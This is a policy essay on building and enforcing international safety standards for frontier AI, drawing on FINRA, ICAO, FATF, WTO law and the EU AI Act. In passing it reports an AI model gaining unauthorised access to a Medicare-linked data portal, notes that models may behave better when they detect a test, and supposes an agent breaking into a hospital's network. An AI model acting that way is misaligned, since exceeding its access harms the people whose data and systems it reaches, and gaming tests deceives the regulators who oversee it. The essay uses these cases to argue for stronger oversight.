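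His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that supervises US brokers and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, runs qualification exams for people who sell securities, and can expel those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and has to approve most of its new rules. A firm generally can't trade with the public unless it joins, so it can't escape a strict rule by leaving.

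FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public governors than industry governors. The board now has 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, so public governors have half the votes. They must have no material business relationship with a broker, but they may have had one in the past. The current 11 include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, an investment bank. PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, complains in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors join after long careers in the industry and that advocates for investors rarely get a seat.

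FINRA's record is also a reason for caution. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG, using only public information, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but bias alone doesn't easily explain the difference between 13 and none. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

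An industry-funded regulator would probably be weaker in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and depends little on most of them. If three developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each could threaten to withdraw a third of its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, in which credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debts they rated. It also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a major target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had on this scale.

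### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive soon supported Hassabis's proposal. By 17 July the White House was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan then stalled, which 李 attributes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

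The three companies therefore decided to start without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, as Stan describes, but the companies hadn't decided what enforcement powers it would have. The White House may still give such an industry body some official role.

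In September the organisers were also unsure whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them considered too small for the job. They didn't expect Meta or most open-source developers to be among the first companies assessed. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes accepted, the head of an organisation that evaluates these companies would be advising the body that certifies evaluators. Barring advisers from certification decisions in their own field would address this conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about the field from those decisions.

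Without the SEC or a law behind it, the authority would lack the two features that make FINRA a regulator, which are compulsory membership and a public agency that can reject weak rules. It would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has an interest in saying so because he runs a competitor, but the danger is real. The companies could set a testing requirement that costs them little and costs a smaller rival a year's profit.

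The one considerable advantage of the companies' plan is that it could produce a draft in 2027. Governments could treat that draft as a submission from industry and amend it, as the chairs of the EU Code did with developers' comments.

### China and poorer countries

China doesn't belong to the G7 or the International Network, and Altman's forum is for democracies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A standard that Chinese developers ignore would therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. Hassabis's body could keep those models out of the US market, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether China would heed an American standards body. Kahn adds that a government could build a dangerous model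 purely for its own military, and would not care whether it could be sold in the United States.

China takes part in ISO and IEC, where it has one vote. In the example of the 50-vote ballot, it would need 12 allies to block a draft. The AI subcommittee is therefore the obvious place to agree on vocabulary and incident categories with Chinese experts. It is a poor place to discuss tests for weapons, because neither side would show the other its best test questions. The two governments could instead agree on what a test must demonstrate and each run its own, but each would have to trust the other's result.

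Carney's comparison suggests another way to include China. The G7 founded the Financial Stability Board's predecessor in 1999, and in 2009 the G20 enlarged it to bring in China, India, Brazil and other large economies. An AI board could begin with the countries that find it easiest to agree, as long as its founding text explains how others can join. But countries that join late would have no say in the first standards, and China may prefer the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it is promoting.

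Poorer countries have a formal voice in ISO, where Rwanda's vote in the AI subcommittee counts as much as the United States'. But using that vote well takes specialists who can read long drafts and attend meetings for three years. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, so a small regulator may have to buy the text it wants to apply. In the International Network, Kenya has so far mostly translated and graded tests that other countries ran.

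These countries may also need different things from a standard. A fraud test in English is weak evidence about a model that people use in Kiswahili, and a rule written for hospitals with security teams will not fit a rural clinic. A common fund could pay for experts from poorer countries to join the working groups, and the final text should be free to read. Both would cost very little compared with a single large training run.

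### Writing more slowly than the technology changes

Standards usually take three years to develop, and AI can change a lot in that time. A standard proposed in December 2023 would come out in December 2026, but the first widely used reasoning models appeared about nine months after the proposal date. A drafter in 2023 would have had little reason to specify how long a model may reason before it answers, although this setting can now determine whether a model's score exceeds a limit.

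Revision adds to the delay. Standards bodies generally review each text at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, although a committee can start earlier. Suppose a committee begins work today on a standard for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimated, the same abilities will need

- 2.1 × 10^25 operations when the standard comes out in three years
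- 1.6 × 10^24 operations at its first five-year review.

By then the standard would not cover models that needed only a sixty-fourth of its threshold. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so efficiency may improve faster than this.

ISO and IEC have quicker documents for subjects that are still changing.

| Document | Who approves it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Participating members and all other voting countries | Every 5 years |
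| Technical Specification | Two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote | Every 3 years |
| Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of those members | Within 3 years, with a maximum life of 6 |
| International Workshop Agreement | The participants in an open workshop | Within 3 years, with a maximum life of 6 |

Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle* gives the three-year interval for Technical Specifications. These suit subjects on which experts agree about the general method but not yet about the details, as is roughly the case with AI evaluation. A workshop agreement can be ready in less than a year. Under the fast-track procedure, a text that another organisation has already written goes straight to the enquiry ballot. The International Network could use this procedure to turn its guidance into an international standard in perhaps a year, if enough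 countries supported it.

Even a year is too long to wait between updates to the tests, because new models can make a set of questions too easy within months. Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated "perhaps quarterly to start", which would allow twelve updates in the three years ISO needs for one standard.

Frequent updates also cause problems. A model that passed in March and one that passed in June may have taken tests of different difficulty, so the testers would have to run some old and new tests side by side. The people who update the tests could also change which models a country allows by replacing an easy task with a hard one, without any parliament or committee voting on it. The standard should therefore fix the rules for changing a test. For example, testers could replace a test once the best model scored above 90% or the questions leaked, and two institutes would have to try the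 new version first. Each test could also expire after a year unless the institutes renewed it, so that a slow committee could not leave an outdated one in force.

### Dividing the work

No single author is good at everything, as this rough comparison shows.

| Author | Speed | Who takes part | Expertise | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | About 3 years | National bodies, including China's and those of many poorer countries | General, plus companies' specialists | Moderate, since companies supply many of the experts |
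| CEN and CENELEC | More than 3 years for the AI Act | European national bodies | Similar to ISO and IEC | Moderate |
| Independent chairs, as for the EU Code | 9 months | Anyone may comment, but the chairs decide | High | Fairly high |
| The International Network | Months for guidance | Nine countries and the EU | High in testing, uneven between members | High, apart from needing access to models |
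| The planned Standards Authority | Months, if it launches | Initially three US companies | Very high | Low |
| A board like the Financial Stability Board | Depends on the bodies it coordinates | Governments and their regulators | Borrowed from those bodies | High |

ISO and IEC should write the standards for vocabulary, report formats and record-keeping, because these change slowly and are useful everywhere. The International Network should write the test methods and keep them current, with independent chairs to settle disagreements. Elected governments should set the limits, as they do in food safety.

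Companies should give evidence at every stage but have no vote on the tests or limits. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a similar separation for funding, in which only money from outside the AI industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This is better than FINRA's arrangement because a company that stopped paying would damage the tools but couldn't influence the definitions. Governments would have to cover the rest, and a few dozen specialists would cost them less than repeating the same tests in seven countries.

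## Getting companies and governments to follow the standard

A developer that skips the expensive tests in a standard saves money and can release its model sooner than a rival that runs them. Unless following the standard brings a benefit or ignoring it brings a penalty, careful companies will be at a disadvantage. Governments can fix this by passing laws, but no higher body can pass laws for them, so they need other reasons to follow an international standard.

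### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way to get companies to follow the standard is to refer to it in law. A law can make the standard compulsory, or it can set a general duty, such as keeping risks low, and accept the standard as one way of meeting that duty. A compulsory standard is easier to enforce, but it ties developers to a test that may be out of date. A general duty suits AI better because it lets developers use a newer method if they can show that it works at least as well.

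Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that don't follow the standard. Since October 2014, the UK has required suppliers for some contracts that involve personal data to hold a certificate in basic computer security. A health ministry could similarly require an independent assessment of any AI model it buys. Such a rule affects only companies that want the contract, and a government that badly needs the best model may waive it.

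Courts can hold companies to a standard after something has gone wrong. In March 1928, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and sailed into a gale off New Jersey, where the coal barges they were towing sank. The tugs' owner argued that few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) a US appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, ignoring a published standard gives lawyers for a developer's victims useful evidence, but a developer that follows a weak standard written by the industry may still be liable.

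Insurers can reward good practice before an accident by charging less to insure a model that has passed an assessment. Fire insurers similarly backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are almost no claims for the worst AI harms. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

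Liability and insurance work poorly for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 million. Its financial incentive to prevent the accident is therefore at most a tenth of what it should be.

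### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where relevant ones exist. A government can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a regulation pursues such an aim and follows the standard, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless another member proves otherwise.

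Peru used this agreement to win a dispute about sardines. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines, and Peru exported a different one. The Codex food standard allowed sellers to call Peru's species sardines if the label also gave, for example, its country or region of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard, and the EU changed the rule.

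A later case, about tuna, matters more for deciding who writes an AI standard. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that a text counts as an international standard only if the body that adopts it is open to the relevant organisations of at least all WTO members. A text from the G7, the International Network or three American companies would fail that test, while one from ISO should pass. Sending a finished text through ISO would therefore give it a legal status that those other groups can't.

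Trade law is still a weak way to enforce an AI standard. The agreement covers goods, such as a medical device that contains a model, but a chatbot on a foreign server is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on services cover standards in much less detail. Governments could also invoke national security for most frontier models. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

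### How aviation audits governments

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which adopts standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and accident investigations. A state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it, but under Article 38 it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Article 33 requires states to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's.

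For decades, countries largely had to take each other's word for this. ICAO began regular audits in 1999, after a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes a list of 790 questions, for example on whether the authority has enough trained inspectors. The score is simple:

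score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions gets 70%. The formula gives every question the same weight, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

| Average score of 159 countries | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
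| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 68.7% |

Countries have found it easier to pass laws than to fix problems. The gap is widest in West and Central Africa, where countries averaged 82.6% on law and 35.7% on fixing known problems. Some countries improve quickly. African Pilot (2026) reports that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.2% to 91.5% after ICAO checked its corrections in April 2026, when the world average was 70.4%.

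ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can use its findings to restrict flights. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand wasn't properly checking airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December, after its own review, the US regulator barred them from starting new services to the United States. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The US restriction lasted until April 2025.

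It is harder to show that the audits made flying safer. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number that would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. The actual number is far lower, but the rate had already been falling for decades as aircraft and training improved, and would probably have kept falling without audits. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors".

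Results from repeat audits are also mixed. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The net gain was 4.9 points per audit. Because a country's score can fall between audits, a good result shouldn't stay valid indefinitely. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the programme's new head wants to explore time limits for old audit results. ICAO has also trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish procedures that people use from those that merely exist.

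An AI version could immediately borrow the duty to declare differences. Each government would publish where its rules depart from the international standard and why, so a developer or a foreign regulator could see what an assessment from that country left out. Auditing governments would take longer, but the questions aren't hard to write. Auditors could ask whether the authority can demand an unreleased model, whether it has people who can test one, and what it did about the last serious finding.

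### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The G7 has already created one body whose standards governments find hard to ignore. In 1989 it joined with the European Commission and eight other countries to set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. One of FATF's 40 recommendations is that banks should find out who their customers are. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, most through regional bodies. Experts from other countries review each country or territory and grade both its laws and how well they work.

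FATF publishes two lists after its meetings. The "grey list" names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to a plan to correct them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 in June, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18. The "black list" consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks other countries to make extra checks on business with Myanmar and to take stronger measures against the other two, such as closing North Korean banks' branches.

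The grey list carries no such penalty. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator, explains that FATF doesn't require extra checks on these countries and advises banks against cutting off whole classes of customers. But after the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime office said that banks should consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank that fears a fine may decide to stop doing business with a small country.

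*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a quarter, that is about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. A country recovers only 40% to 70% of the loss when it leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. An earlier IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), also found a large fall in inflows.

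Other studies found little or no effect. They mostly used annual data, which can hide a sudden change, and countries are listed for weaknesses that could deter investors anyway. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to address both problems by using more frequent data and looking for a jump at the date of publication. That makes their estimate more convincing, but it measures pressure on governments, and they state that it isn't evidence of less money laundering.

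FATF's own figures suggest that many countries have adopted rules without applying them effectively. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed had low to moderate success in getting banks, lawyers and other businesses to prevent money laundering. About half had adequate rules for revealing who really owns a company, and 9% applied them effectively. FATF complained of a "tick box" approach. Its latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to results.

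The other complaint is that the lists are unfair. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and they cite work arguing that the lists trap such countries in cycles of superficial compliance. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. That at least partly reflects performance, since more than 80% of FATF's members understood and responded to their risks well, compared with 19% of countries that belonged only to regional bodies. FATF has also listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. But being listed for the same weakness hurts a poor country more because it depends more on foreign banks.

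Brookings cites FATF as a model of the enforcement an AI standard needs, but it is hard to find an equivalent of the banks that FATF relies on. The closest are the companies that rent out computing power, which could refuse to serve a developer with no valid assessment. Three of the largest (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also develop AI models, so they would be policing their competitors and themselves. Neither peer reviews nor a list of countries with weak AI oversight would do much to influence the United States and China, and the list could punish dozens of countries that have no frontier developer.

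### Laws that already apply to AI developers

The EU gives standards the clearest legal role. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission requested and has listed in the EU's official journal. If a developer follows one, regulators must presume that it complies with the parts of the AI Act which that standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). Regulators can still prove otherwise, but the developer doesn't have to prove from scratch that its method is good enough. An ISO text gets this status only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it.

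Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance. The Code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but the Commission can take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

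Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

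California relies more on developers' own rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework, explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and follow the framework. Ziosi describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. The weakness is that a developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. An international standard would give the state something to compare each framework with.

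New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists the features the three laws share, which are published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and accountability through audits. It also notes that Illinois requires independent verification. OpenAI hopes matching state laws will become a national standard in practice, but wants federal experts to handle national security risks and highly technical reviews. That division is sensible if the federal government does the reviews. Otherwise, it would mostly limit what the states can check.

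Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties. Developers would have to:

- protect their models throughout development and use
- look for serious risks and keep them under control
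- let independent evaluators test their models
- tell the government quickly about any major incident
- make their safety and security frameworks public
- revise their practices when standards change

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The duties are part of the "Australian Standards for AI" that the government promised in July in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. These "standards" will be legal duties, so they still need a technical text to specify, for example, what counts as an independent evaluation. There is no bill yet. Mills expects one in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*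 (2026) reported that the government hadn't set a date.

| | Main duty | Role for an international standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Presumption of conformity, once Europe has adopted and listed it | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model |
| California | Publish a framework and follow it | The framework must explain how the developer uses it | $1 million per violation |
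| Australia (planned) | Six safety and security duties | Not settled | "Significant", with no amount yet |

How a penalty compares with the reward for breaking the rule matters more than its size. Suppose a developer with revenue of €50 billion could earn an extra €1 billion by skipping some tests and releasing its model two months early. The maximum EU fine would be €1.5 billion. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected fine is only €300 million, so the developer can still expect to profit from cheating. The expected fine would exceed the gain only if the chance of getting caught were above two in three. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter this developer even if the state caught it every time. The power to withdraw a model is a much stronger threat, because withdrawal takes away the income that made cheating attractive.

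### Access as a reward

Governments could also reward compliance with access to the best models. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies and would use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders didn't link the scheme to any standard, but Altman soon did. Lehane quotes Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would make the technology available to those that "participate and follow the rules".

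This could persuade governments to join, since several had just lost access. But it puts pressure on the governments seeking access, even though developers create most of the risk that an assessment standard deals with. Such a government may have no frontier developer, in which case almost the only rules it could break are those on how its own agencies and companies use and protect the model. The United States, as the main supplier, would decide who had followed the rules.

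Withholding models as a punishment could also backfire, because a country without the best defensive tools is easier to attack, and criminals who break into its hospitals' networks can use them to reach networks in other countries. A better reward would be to give developers faster approval and access to government contracts in every participating country in return for one assessment that meets the standard.

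### One assessment for several countries

Under *mutual recognition*, countries accept each other's assessments. A narrow version covers only testing, so a laboratory in Japan could test a model against Canada's rules and Canada would accept the result. A broader version also covers the rules, so a model that is legal in Japan would automatically be legal in Canada. The narrow version suits AI better because countries can share test results and still set different limits.

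Countries need a great deal of preparation before they can rely on each other's inspections. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed an agreement that included accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories. They didn't start relying on those inspections until November 2017, and the arrangement didn't cover every EU country until July 2019. Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were as good as its own, which for the United States meant checking more than two dozen national systems.

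For AI, each country would need an accredited laboratory whose results on a reference model match those of the other countries' laboratories. The country would have to give partners the full test file when they ask, including the parts the developer wants to keep secret, and warn them quickly if it finds a mistake. Its law would have to let its regulator rely on a foreign laboratory's results, and stop relying on them if that laboratory's work gets worse.

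Recognition can also spread a mistaken assessment from one country to others. Many countries had relied heavily on the US regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. A country therefore needs the right to suspend recognition in an emergency, and enough expertise to judge when to do so.

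A second laboratory repeating the most important tests would catch some of these errors. If each laboratory misses a particular fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. Two assessments would still be much cheaper than one in each of the seven G7 countries.

### How enforcement fails

Paper compliance is the best-documented failure, since both ICAO and FATF found that countries improve their laws faster than their practice. Companies can go further and design a product to pass the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only then. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models may also behave better than usual when they detect signs of a test, even if nobody at the company intended it, so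 a regulator should check records of real use as well as test results.

Developers can't escape the EU's rules by moving abroad unless they also give up their European customers, because the rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. Shipping has a similar solution. Owners can register ships in countries with lax rules, but since 1982 European ports have had a joint system for inspecting foreign-registered ships.

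A developer can still refuse to serve a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Australia has about 27 million people, so a developer would lose far less by leaving it than by leaving the EU. Smaller countries would have more influence if they adopted the same requirements and recognised each other's assessments, because a developer that refused the requirements would then lose all of their markets.

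Governments can't use market access to enforce the standard on models that a developer uses only internally. A company could do its riskiest research in a country with no rules and sell nothing there. If one of its agents then broke into a hospital's computers in another country, that country could prosecute or sue the company, but only the country where the company did the research could have required an assessment beforehand.

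That country will often be the United States, which has a history of exempting itself from rules it expects others to follow. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave it the lowest grade for finding out who owns its companies. Congress passed a law to correct this, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States from the law's main reporting duty. The United States stayed off the grey list throughout. Other countries may also hesitate to enforce their AI rules against American developers, because President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US technology companies.

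No measure can fully ensure that the United States follows the standard. Other governments can require an assessment before an AI system is sold in their markets, and they can publish where US rules differ from the standard. American states can also refer to the standard in their own laws, which may matter more than foreign pressure because most of the leading US developers are based in California. A federal law could prevent this by overriding state laws.

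Most of these methods don't work on models with downloadable weights. If 50,000 people download a model on its first day and a regulator orders its withdrawal on the second, up to 50,000 copies remain. The regulator can tell websites to stop hosting the model and cloud companies to stop running it. That would make the model less convenient to use, but the regulator can't reach the copies on private machines. A fine works only if the developer has money or customers in the country that imposes it.

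For models whose weights will be published, the standard has to take effect before release. The developer could first let a few hundred vetted testers use the model on its own servers, and publish the weights only if an independent assessment found the risk acceptable without safeguards. A developer in a country that doesn't require this could still publish a dangerous model for the whole world, and other countries would have to rely on their own defences.
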